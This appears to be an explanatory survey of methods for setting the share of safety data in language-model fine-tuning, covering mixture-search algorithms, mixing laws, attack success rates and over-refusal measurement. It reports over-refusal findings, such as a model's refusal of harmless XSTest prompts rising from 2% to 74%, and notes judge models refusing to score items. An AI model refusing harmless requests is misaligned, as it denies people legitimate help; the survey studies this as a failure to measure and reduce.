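# Choosing the Share of Safety Data in Fine-Tuning with Data-Mixture Optimization

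## Safety data in a fine-tuning mixture, and how its effect is measured

Data-mixture optimization automatically chooses what proportion of a model's training examples comes from each of several datasets. Researchers developed most of its methods for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from trillions of words. Fine-tuning, the shorter stage that follows, continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, mostly requests with good answers, so that the model follows instructions instead of continuing a text. To make the model also refuse dangerous requests, developers add safety data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals or careful answers. A model trained on too little safety data still helps people who want to do harm, but adding too much makes it start refusing people with harmless intentions.

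Fine-tuning data come from several sources because no single dataset covers everything an assistant has to do. The Allen Institute for AI tested categories of data separately for Olmo 3, its open family of models. It trained separate models, each on a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 examples from one other category. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that nearly every dataset improved results on at least one benchmark, so the final data include some of each.

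A mixture is the set of proportions in which training draws on different datasets. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write it as a vector k = (k₁, …, kₙ), where kᵢ is the probability that the next training example comes from dataset i. The entries are non-negative and sum to one. A mixture of chat, mathematics, code and safety data might be (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05). The last entry is the safety share, the fraction of the fine-tuning mixture that is safety data. The other three are general data, meaning examples with no safety purpose. Because the entries sum to one, raising the safety share lowers the share of general data. If the model then behaves differently, the cause may be the added safety data or the reduction in general data.

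### Training on answers and training on pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Each example consists of a request x and a target answer y. The model assigns a probability to every token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the request and the tokens before it. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

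L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Here π is the model's output distribution. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the training set is the union of a general dataset and a safe one, and the same loss applies to both. The model is trained to imitate refusals just like any other answer, and a short answer contributes fewer terms to the sum than a long one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually follows SFT and works on pairs of answers. Each data point has a request x, a preferred answer y₊ and a dispreferred answer y₋; for a harmful request, the preferred answer can be a refusal and the dispreferred one an answer that complies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, keep a frozen reference model π₀, normally the model that came out of SFT, and define the loss on one pair as

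L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by more than it raises that of the other answer. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect on the update, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none. In DPO, a safety share is a share of pairs.

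With either loss, developers can train all of the model's weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones.

### Three ways to set the share

The definition above treats the safety share as a sampling probability. At a share of 5%, a batch of 100 examples holds five safety examples on average. A loss weight can produce the same emphasis. For example, training can draw 50 safety and 50 general examples, average the loss within each group, and multiply the two averages by 0.05 and 0.95. The expected update is the same, but half of the computation goes to safety examples, which carry only 5% of the weight. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) built a loss-weight version and a sampling version of their mixing algorithm, and they give this wasted computation as the reason to prefer sampling when the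 weights are very unequal.

Many developers decide how many safety examples to include, pool them with the rest of the data and train on the pool. As Corrado and colleagues point out, a dataset twice as large then counts twice as much in the total loss, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the safety share this way, adding 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety instructions to the same 20,000 general ones, for shares from 0.5% to 9.1%.

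The number of safety examples also determines how often each one is repeated, which a sampling probability or loss weight alone does not specify. If 300 safety examples make up 10% of 20,000 draws, the model sees each one six or seven times. With 2,000 examples, it sees each one about once. Both runs have a safety share of 10%, but there is no reason to expect the resulting models to behave the same, because a model that sees a few examples many times can overfit to them.

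The safety share also depends on whether it is counted in examples or tokens, because refusals tend to be short. Suppose a developer adds 300 refusals of 40 tokens each to 20,000 general examples of 300 tokens each. The safety share is 300 out of 20,300 examples, or about 1.5%, but only 12,000 out of 6,012,000 tokens, or about 0.2%. The token share is closer to the refusals' weight in the SFT loss, which sums over tokens, but the example share better indicates how many different harmful requests the model was trained on.

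The gap between the share of samples and the share of tokens is just as wide in practice. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives both shares for a model with 688 billion parameters (weights). Safety data in the main SFT stage made up 0.88% of all SFT samples but 0.14% of all SFT tokens. Mathematics, which has long worked solutions, made up about 7.5% of samples but 25.8% of tokens. Studies of safety data usually report the share of samples, and a percentage without a unit normally means that.

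### Building an assistant and adapting a finished one

Developers choose a safety share in two situations. In one, they are building an assistant from a pretrained model, and safety data are one of many kinds of training data. The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model in *Olmo 3* contain 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642 (about 4%) come from three safety datasets. Roughly 42% of the examples cover mathematics and science, and 30% cover coding. The model then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning, each with its own data, so the SFT safety data are only part of its safety training.

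In the other situation, the assistant already refuses harmful requests, and someone fine-tunes it for a single task, such as medical questions or translation. Its refusals weaken although the task data contain nothing harmful, and the safety data are meant to prevent this. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported the weakening in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat after training on ordinary instruction data. It also tested mixing different numbers of safety samples into the fine-tuning set as a remedy.

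How much fine-tuning erodes a model's safety depends on the learning rate, the size of each training step, as well as on the data. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three finished assistants on seven tasks and compared how often each model complied with harmful requests before and after. When they raised the learning rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁴, the increase in compliance was substantially larger in all three models on most of the tasks. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to choose the more harmful setting. In their main comparisons, they mixed task data and safety data at 100 to 1, or about 72 safety examples for 7,168 school mathematics problems.

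The right share of safety data may therefore differ between building an assistant and adapting a finished model. In the first case, the safety data have to teach refusals to a model that may rarely refuse, and they compete with a dozen other kinds of data. In the second, they only have to preserve behaviour the model has already learned, but the rest of the mixture may be a single narrow task that steadily weakens that behaviour.

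### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of harmful requests in a test that the model fulfils, so a lower rate is safer. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts engineered to get around a model's refusals, but many tests state the harmful request plainly. HarmBench, a common test, has 400 harmful requests.

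Reading thousands of responses by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers usually have a judge model score them. The judge takes the request and the response and outputs either a label, safe or unsafe, or a score that counts as unsafe above some cut-off. For example, Zhang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, to judge responses to three sets of harmful requests, including HarmBench. For each set, they divided the number of unsafe responses by the number of responses that received a valid label, and then averaged the three rates.

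A low ASR is easy to get. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, observe that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. The second measure guards against this. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one, and the over-refusal rate is the fraction of such requests that the model turns down. XSTest contains 250 of them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, along with 200 unsafe contrasts, such as one about killing a person. OR-Bench does the same job on a larger scale, with 80,000 prompts. WildJailbreak, which *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced, supplies both kinds, so that researchers can report an ASR on its harmful items and a refusal rate on its benign ones. (It is also the name of a training set, and 41,100 of the Olmo 3 safety examples come from it.)

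The rate of unsafe responses and the rate of over-refusal are each misleading without the other. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse harmful political requests. Its rate of unsafe responses across a broader set of harm tests fell from 26% to 0.14%, but its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across finished models in *OR-Bench*. They ranked 32 models by how many toxic prompts they rejected and again by how many harmless ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89. The models differ in many ways, so this does not prove that safety data cause over-refusal, but it suggests that developers seldom got a model to reject more toxic prompts without also rejecting more harmless ones.

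Developers try to weaken this link with benign counterparts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers so that the model learns to tell the two apart by more than their vocabulary. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 benign examples that matched the wording of the harmful data limited over-refusal better than about 22,000 general instructions did.

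Developers also differ in whether they count benign counterparts in the safety share. SK Telecom reported a single figure for safety data that included harmful requests, harmless requests close to them and cases prone to over-refusal. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) counts safety and over-refusal examples separately. Its experiment combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with five numbers of over-refusal examples between 600 and 1,400, and the best balance of unsafe rate and over-refusal rate came at 1,200 of each. SK Telecom's method would count all 2,400 as safety data, which would double the safety share for the same number of harmful requests.

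The scores can also be unreliable, especially for harmfulness. Over-refusal is fairly easy to measure, because OR-Bench mostly detects refusals by matching stock phrases, and in sample checks this method came within 2.4 percentage points of a judge model's verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on responses to jailbreaks. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at spotting explicit violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

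A judge may also return no score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a conversation test in which the judge refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the answer. The software logged no error, and the two items dropped out of the average unnoticed. An ASR computed only over validly labelled responses can have the same problem, so the number of unlabelled responses matters too.

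Using one judge throughout a study removes some of these problems, because its mistakes then affect every mixture. They may not affect them all equally, though, since changing the mixture can change the style of the answers as well as their content, and judges are sensitive to style.

### The question

Mixture search, any automatic method for choosing the proportions of a mixture, is well established in pretraining. There it often uses a proxy model, a smaller stand-in for the model that developers want to train. Does mixture search still work when one of the targets is refusal or harmlessness?

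Corrado and colleagues treat harmlessness as one task among several, so an algorithm can set the weight of safety data just as it sets the weight of coding data. The results of Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a few hundred safety examples are enough to change a model's behaviour, which supports the simpler rule of using a small fixed share. Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of safety examples matters more than their number.

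## Finding mixture weights with proxy models and reweighting during training

A developer could compare two mixtures by training a full model on each and testing both, but doing this for many candidates takes too much compute. Chen and colleagues describe mixture search as two nested optimization problems. The outer problem is to choose the proportions and the inner problem is to train a model on them, so scoring a single mixture takes a complete training run. Practical methods use less compute. Some search with a small model before the main run, while others adjust the proportions as the main model trains.

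### DoReMi and excess loss

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) chose the pretraining mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model by training two 280-million-parameter models. They used the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia and biomedical papers.

The developer first trains a small reference model on the default proportions and freezes it. Its loss on each dataset shows how well a model of that size can learn to predict that kind of text. The developer then trains a proxy model of the same size from scratch. At every step, the algorithm raises the weights of the datasets on which the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's. After the run, the developer averages the weights over all steps, discards the proxy, and trains the large model on data drawn in those proportions.

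The comparison uses excess loss, which is the proxy's loss on a dataset minus the reference model's. Excess loss is high when the reference model has learned a dataset and the proxy has not. The proxy's loss alone can be high because the text is hard for any model to predict, and training on more of that text would not help. Xie and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the proxy's loss alone, which favours the hardest datasets, and on the reference model's loss alone, which favours the easiest. Neither version matched the gains from excess loss.

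Let kᵢ be the weight of dataset i, Lᵢ(θ) the average loss per token on that dataset for a proxy with parameters θ, and Lᵢ(ref) the same average for the reference model. The objective is

min over θ, max over k: Σᵢ kᵢ [Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(ref)]

The maximum puts all the weight on the dataset with the largest excess loss. The minimum then trains the model to reduce that loss. In practice the algorithm moves the weights gradually, with an exponentiated-gradient update. The derivative of the objective with respect to kᵢ is the excess loss on dataset i, and the update multiplies each weight by an exponential of it:

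kᵢ′ = kᵢ · exp(η eᵢ)

new kᵢ = (1 − c) · kᵢ′ / Σⱼ kⱼ′ + c/n

Here n is the number of datasets and eᵢ is the average excess loss per token in the current batch. If the proxy predicts a token better than the reference model does, the algorithm counts that token's excess loss as zero. The step size η is 1. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one again, and the constant c, set to 0.001, keeps every weight above zero.

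Suppose a fine-tuning mixture has a general dataset and a safety dataset, each with a weight of 0.5. On the first batch, the excess loss is 0.2 on general data and 0.6 on safety data. The update gives 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.611 and 0.5 × e^0.6 = 0.911. Dividing both by their sum, 1.522, gives weights of 0.401 and 0.599, which the smoothing barely changes. The proxy now trains with more weight on safety data and catches up there, so on the second batch the excess loss is 0.4 on general data and 0.1 on safety data. The update gives 0.401 × e^0.4 = 0.598 and 0.599 × e^0.1 = 0.662, which become weights of 0.475 and 0.525 after division. If the run ended here, the safety share averaged over the two updates would be 56%.

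A developer who applied this result to fine-tuning would need to account for the length of examples, because the proxy's objective averages the loss per token within each dataset, whereas the main run draws whole examples. This matters less in pretraining, where most sequences can be equally long. But if refusals were 40 tokens long and general answers 300, drawing 56% of examples from the safety data would supply only about 15% of the tokens. The safety data would then have much less influence on the main model than they had on the proxy.

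Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. The resulting weights raised the share of general web pages from the default 11% to 61% and cut the share of PubMed Central papers from 10.7% to 0.5%. The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen.

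However, the weights depend on the proxy. Xie and colleagues tried four proxy sizes between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and the 280-million model gave the best results. The largest proxy did worse and put most of its extra weight on a different web dataset. *CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) reports that DoReMi's weights also fluctuate a lot during the proxy run. It computes weights from how much the datasets overlap in a small model's internal representations instead of comparing losses. In its test, this cut the search from 7.4 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) to 0.8, for a main model that took 56 hours to train.

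### Changing the mixture during the main run

DoReMi keeps the same proportions for the whole main run, although a model may need different data late in training than it does early on. *DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the proportions during SFT and needs no proxy model. It treats the choice of dataset as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to be better. Here each dataset is a machine, and its payout is how much the model learns from it.

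Every 50 training steps, the algorithm measures the payouts. For each dataset, it takes a temporary gradient step on a small batch and computes the relative fall in loss:

rᵢ = average over the batch of (loss before − loss after) / loss before

It rescales these rewards to a common range across datasets and keeps a running average Qᵢ for each one. The new sampling probabilities are

kᵢ = (1 − γ) · pᵢ exp(β Qᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(β Qⱼ) + γ/n

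where pᵢ is the dataset's original share. The constant β, set to 4 or 5, controls how strongly the rewards move the mixture, and γ, set to 0.3, guarantees a minimum share for every dataset. DoReMi multiplies the previous weight by an exponential, but this formula multiplies the original share, so the developers' starting mixture continues to influence the proportions throughout training. When Shin and colleagues removed the original shares from the formula, the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model dropped from 27.7 to 25.9.

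Shin and colleagues tested the method on Tülu 3, an open collection of about 930,000 instruction examples from 19 datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the method averaged 63.1 across ten benchmarks, compared with 61.6 when training drew from each dataset in proportion to its size. They put the extra computation at 12.7% of normal training. That figure includes one forward pass per dataset, which computes the model's predictions, and counts each pass as a third of a training step. But a temporary gradient step also requires a backward pass to compute the gradient. If the method runs a full step and then another forward pass for each dataset, the extra computation is about 51%.

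### Gradient descent on the weights

*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single proxy model and learns the mixture by gradient descent. Sampling probabilities are hard to optimize this way because drawing an example is a discrete event, so *FastMix* draws equally from every dataset and uses loss weights instead. The algorithm can then calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out examples of what the developer wants the model to do.

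After one training step with learning rate η, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to kᵢ is

−η ∇L_val · ∇Lᵢ

This is the negative dot product of two gradients, one from the validation set and one from dataset i. If a training step on dataset i also lowers the validation loss, the dot product is positive and the weight rises, and if the step raises that loss, the weight falls. The full objective adds a fraction of the training loss and a small term that favours even proportions.

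The mixture weights that the search finds therefore depend largely on the validation set. Safety data would gain weight if the validation set contained harmful requests paired with refusals, but if it contained only mathematics, safety data would gain weight only if learning to refuse also improved the model's mathematics.

In their SFT test, Tan and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy to search for a mixture of eight kinds of data, then applied that mixture to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They optimized for performance on two mathematics benchmarks. Because a benchmark score has no gradient, they recommend using the loss on sample answers instead. The FastMix search took 2.2 GPU hours. RegMix, which fits a regression to the results of many proxy runs, took 115.9, and CLIMB, which refines the mixture over several rounds of such runs, took 117.4. RegMix and CLIMB each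 trained 64 proxies, at about 1.8 GPU hours per proxy, so nearly all of the difference came from training one proxy instead of 64. The FastMix model averaged 65.4 on four tests of mathematics, coding and science, 5.5 points more than the CLIMB model.

Tan and colleagues found that the term favouring even proportions had little effect on industrial data. They recommend strictly limiting how much the search can increase any dataset, for example to three times its original size. Under that limit, safety data that started at 1% of a mixture could not go much beyond 3%.

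### Merging models instead of mixing data

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, do not train on any mixtures during the search. They train one expert model on each dataset for a short time, all from the same starting model. To test a mixture, they average the experts' parameters in the same proportions. If Θ₀ stands for the parameters of the starting model and Θᵢ for those of the expert on dataset i, the merged model is

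Θ(k) = Θ₀ + Σᵢ kᵢ (Θᵢ − Θ₀)

Suppose one parameter is 1.0 in the starting model, 1.2 in a general expert and 0.6 in a safety expert. Merging at 90% general and 10% safety sets it to 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.14. Merging takes almost no computation, so a developer can build and benchmark dozens of merged models. Wang and colleagues then fit a predictor to the scores and use it to search the remaining mixtures.

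The method works because a short training run changes the parameters roughly in proportion to the gradient at the start. If gᵢ is that gradient for dataset i, T steps of training on a mixture move the parameters by about −ηT Σᵢ kᵢgᵢ, and merging the experts moves them by the same amount. The difference lies in smaller, second-order terms, which are proportional to

Σᵢⱼ kᵢkⱼ Hᵢgⱼ for mixed training and Σᵢ kᵢ Hᵢgᵢ for merging

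where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on dataset i. The terms in which i and j differ describe how training on one dataset alters the effect of training on another. Merging leaves them out, so the search would miss any such interaction between general and safety data.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on mid-training, a stage before fine-tuning in which a pretrained model learns from carefully selected data. They mixed mathematics, code, web text and SFT examples. Their four experts trained on 20 billion tokens in total, while ten rounds of manual tuning had used 2 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture they found averaged 58.4 across the benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for the manually tuned mixture. They also trained models on 12 other mixtures and found a correlation of 0.92 between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 means an identical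 order.

*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method in pretraining against 96 models trained on real mixtures. When each expert had trained on 30 billion tokens, the rank correlation was 0.81 across all mixtures but only 0.59 among the best quarter of them, so merging was better at separating good mixtures from bad ones than at finding the best of the good ones.

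Merging could be useful for safety because the search doesn't require a gradient of the score. A developer could therefore choose a mixture directly by its ASR and over-refusal rate, whereas DoReMi, DynamixSFT and FastMix all have to use a loss.

### Safety in the published tests

None of the four main papers measured whether the chosen mixture made a model more or less likely to fulfil harmful requests.

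| Method | Signal | Stage tested | Safety data in the mixture | Safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Training loss relative to a reference model | Pretraining | No | No |
| DynamixSFT | Fall in training loss after one step | SFT | Yes, in Tülu 3 | No |
| FastMix | Validation loss | Pretraining and SFT | None reported | No |
| MergeMix | Benchmark scores | Mid-training | None reported | No |

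DynamixSFT comes closest to testing safety data. Its training data, the Tülu 3 collection, includes 50,000 examples from WildGuardMix, 50,000 from WildJailbreak and 10,000 from CoCoNot, which teaches models when not to comply. Together these make up about 12% of the collection. The algorithm adjusted their share every 50 steps, but the ten benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics and instruction following, not safety.

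The formula shows how far the safety share could have moved. With γ at 0.3 and 19 datasets, the three safety datasets start at about 13% of the draws and cannot fall below 4.7%. If their running average reward is 0.3, every other dataset's is 0.5, and β is 5, the safety share drops to 8%. If the rewards are swapped, it rises to 23%. The plots of the changing mixture that Shin and colleagues published come from Tülu 2, an older collection with no dedicated safety dataset, so they do not show which way the safety share moved.

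*DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) uses the training loss to adjust the shares of eight kinds of SFT data, including safety data, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The method gives more data to domains whose loss falls slowly or still has far to fall. Zhang lists the changes for five domains, including a 25% increase for data on tool-using agents and an 8% cut for chat, but does not list the change for safety. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and tool use.

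Song, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Ruyi2 Technical Report*, used proxy models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to choose SFT proportions for a family of production models with up to 14 billion. They report that the method improved mathematics, coding, reasoning and dialogue, but they too do not mention its effect on refusals. Corrado and colleagues, who adapted DoReMi's excess loss to DPO, are an exception because they included harmlessness among the tasks.

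### What the signal has to track

All of these methods need a signal that improves when the model's behaviour improves. Corrado and colleagues explicitly assume this of losses, which they say tend to predict performance. Wang and colleagues chose benchmark scores instead, because a lower loss does not reliably lead to better results on complex tasks.

Loss could be especially misleading for refusals, because it covers every token of the answer while a single token can decide whether the model refuses. Suppose a refusal has 40 tokens and starts with "Sorry", and the model always picks the most likely token. At first it gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.4 and "Sure" 0.6, so it complies. If training swaps the two probabilities, the model refuses, but the average loss per token falls by only 0.01. If training instead raises the probability of each of the other 39 tokens from 0.80 to 0.85, the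 average loss falls by 0.06 and the model still complies. A search guided by loss would score the second change about six times higher.

The loss on refusals also does not measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request can reproduce the refusals in the safety data perfectly. The search can detect over-refusal only if the developer adds benign counterparts to the harmful requests, either as a separate dataset or in the validation set.

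Benchmark scores measure the behaviour itself, but a search that uses scores from merged models or small proxies relies on those models ranking mixtures in the same order as the full model. Wang et al. and Li et al. checked this for abilities such as mathematics and coding, but not for refusal.

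## Predicting the best mixture with laws fitted to small runs

DoReMi, DynamixSFT and FastMix each produce one set of mixture weights per run. A mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss for any mixture. To fit one, a developer trains a few dozen small models on different proportions, measures their losses on held-out text and adjusts the formula's coefficients until its predictions match. A standard optimizer then finds the proportions with the lowest predicted loss, and the developer trains the large model once. If priorities change, the developer can use the same formula to find new proportions without training more small models.

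Reweighting methods also depend on a relation between proportions and loss, although they leave it implicit. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aioli* that existing methods all minimize average loss under some such relation. They found that the methods set the relation's parameters inaccurately, and they attribute the methods' inconsistent results to this.

### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two datasets, code from GitHub and general web pages. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from 25% to 75% code. After they subtracted a constant from each loss, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as the dataset's share rose. They then trained models on 32 mixtures of code, web pages and books, fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of them and tested the formulas on the other eight. Two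 formulas predicted the losses well, and they kept the one with fewer coefficients:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + aᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ kⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from dataset i, and kⱼ is the share of dataset j in the training mixture. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and aᵢ, normally positive, scales the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how training on dataset j affects Lᵢ. If it is negative, more of dataset j lowers Lᵢ. In a fit to five broad groups of text from the Pile, most groups had little effect on one another. However, training on dialogue lowered the loss on web text, and training on symbolic data (code and mathematics) raised the loss on prose.

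Most scaling laws use powers instead of exponentials. Ye and colleagues rejected a power of the share because it grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Real losses stay moderate, since a model that has seen no code can still predict some of it from what it learned elsewhere. This difference matters for safety data, whose share is often close to zero.

To avoid training large models, "Data Mixing Laws" trains models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures. For each mixture, it extrapolates the loss to more training steps and then to a larger model, and it fits the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture that the law predicted to be best performed about as well as one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

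### Choosing the exchange rate

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on one safety dataset and one general dataset, with a safety share of r. The general share is then 1 − r, so each law needs only one slope. Suppose the fitted laws, with invented numbers, are

safety loss = 0.5 + exp(0.4 − 6r)

general loss = 1.0 + exp(−1.5 + 1.2r)

With no safety data, the safety loss is 1.99 and the general loss is 1.22. Raising r lowers the safety loss steeply and raises the general loss slowly. To find a single best r, the developer has to add the two losses, with some weight w on the general loss. The weighted sum is lowest where a small increase in r lowers one term by as much as it raises the other:

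6 exp(0.4 − 6r) = 1.2w exp(−1.5 + 1.2r)

Solving for r gives r = (1.9 − ln 0.2w) / 7.2.

| Weight on general loss | Best safety share | Safety loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 26% | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| 23 | 5% | 1.59 | 1.24 |

Every row uses the same two laws and changes only the weight. Above a weight of about 33, the best safety share is zero. Extra data would not settle which row is right, because the runs measure how each share affects each loss but not how much general answer quality a developer should give up for better refusals.

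A developer can set a limit on the general loss instead of choosing a weight. Ye and colleagues did this when they continued training a finished 70-million-parameter model on a mixture of Python code and the Pile, its original training data. They fitted the law to four mixtures and solved for the share of code that would leave the loss on the Pile unchanged. The model they trained at that share did about as well as the original on the Pile and better on Python. Adapting a finished assistant is a similar problem. The developer has to choose the limit, just as they would the weight. In the invented example, a limit of 1.25 on the general loss would cap the safety share at about 9.5%.

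### Other formulas

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, include the amount of training in the law:

Lᵢ = (Aᵢ / kᵢ^αᵢ) · (Bᵢ / s^βᵢ + Cᵢ)

Here s is the number of training steps. The first factor is a power of the dataset's own share. If αᵢ is 0.1, for example, halving the share raises the loss by about 7%. The second factor describes how loss falls with longer training, down to a floor set by Cᵢ. The law has five coefficients per dataset, or 110 for the 22 datasets of the Pile, compared with 528 for the exponential law.

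BiMix predicted the final losses of training runs from their earlier checkpoints with an average error below 0.2%. Predicting losses for mixtures that were not in the fit was harder. On the Pile, the law explained 97% of the variation in loss for the average dataset but only 79% for the worst one.

The formula is compact because each dataset's loss depends only on that dataset's own share. If safety data made a model worse at chat, BiMix would model the whole effect as a result of the smaller share of chat data. A dataset's predicted loss also becomes infinite when its share is zero, so the predicted best mixture always includes some of every dataset. One advantage of the law for safety data is that Ge and colleagues tested shares as low as 0.07%.

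Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, add the size of the model. Their additive law is

L = E + 1 / (Σᵢ Cᵢ kᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on a target dataset, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms are the usual scaling law for language models, in which loss falls with more parameters and more data. The mixture appears only in the second term. Cᵢ measures how much dataset i helps with the target, and γᵢ controls how quickly more of it stops helping. Because the mixture term is separate from the others, the best mixture is the same for a small model and a large one. Chen and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the ranking of mixtures stays essentially unchanged with scale.

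The joint law drops that assumption by making A and B depend on the mixture:

A = (Σᵢ Cᵢᴬ kᵢ)^γᴬ, and likewise for B

The best proportions can then change as the model or the training run grows. Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven datasets, and used them to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.3% on a set of web pages to 4.5% on Wikipedia, where the joint law's error was 2.1%. They found that about 10 mixtures were enough to fit a law for four datasets, and about 20 for six or eight.

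The target dataset does not have to be part of the training mixture. Shukor and colleagues searched for the pretraining proportions that would minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset for training assistants. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when trained with those proportions and 25 when trained with the standard ones. A developer could similarly use a set of refusals as the target. But Shukor and colleagues gave every dataset a share of at least 10% in their fitting runs, so predicting the effect of a safety share of 1% or 5% would require extrapolation. They also did not study fine-tuning, which they call an important setting.

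RegMix does without a fixed formula. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 models with just 1 million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 Pile datasets. They then fitted two regression models to the results. The first was linear:

y = ω₀ + Σᵢ ωᵢ kᵢ

where y is the loss or score to predict and ωᵢ is the effect of dataset i's share. A linear function always reaches its minimum by putting all the weight on one dataset, so by itself it cannot represent a balance between safety and general data. The second model, LightGBM, adds up many small decision trees and can represent curves and interactions. With either model, a developer can score a million candidate mixtures in under 10 seconds. Liu and colleagues average the 100 best and train the large model on the result.

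In a test on 64 mixtures using models with 1 billion parameters, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.97 for the decision trees and 0.88 for the linear model. For the same total computation, 512 small models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 trained on 0.8 billion each.

RegMix can predict any measurable score, including an attack success rate, but its sampling would need to change for safety data. Liu and colleagues draw mixtures around the natural sizes of the datasets so that a dataset with less than 1% of the tokens does not get a large weight. If safety data made up 0.14% of SFT tokens, as it did at SK Telecom, few of the 512 runs would include a high safety share.

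*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a reason why losses follow such patterns. It treats a dataset as a collection of skills, a few common and many rare. Datasets share the common skills, such as grammar, but differ in the rare ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns the most frequent first. Raising the share of code makes rare coding skills more frequent, so they take the place of rare skills from other datasets. The loss on one dataset therefore depends on the shares of the others.

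The model also learns each skill more accurately when it sees more examples of it, so datasets that are harder to learn should get more weight. Refusals in stock wording are easy to predict, so by this account they would get a small share if the only aim were low loss. The formula Dai and Zheng derived from these assumptions fitted pretraining losses better than earlier laws and used fewer coefficients.

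### Laws for fine-tuning

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, base their law for fine-tuning on the number of tokens from each dataset:

Lᵢ = Cᵢ (Nᵢ + mᵢ (N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ)^−βᵢ + Eᵢ

Here N is the total number of training tokens, and Nᵢ is the number from dataset i. The term mᵢ (N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ converts tokens from the other datasets into an equivalent amount of data from dataset i. The exponent βᵢ sets how quickly the loss falls with more data, Cᵢ scales the part of the loss that more data can reduce, and Eᵢ is the part that remains.

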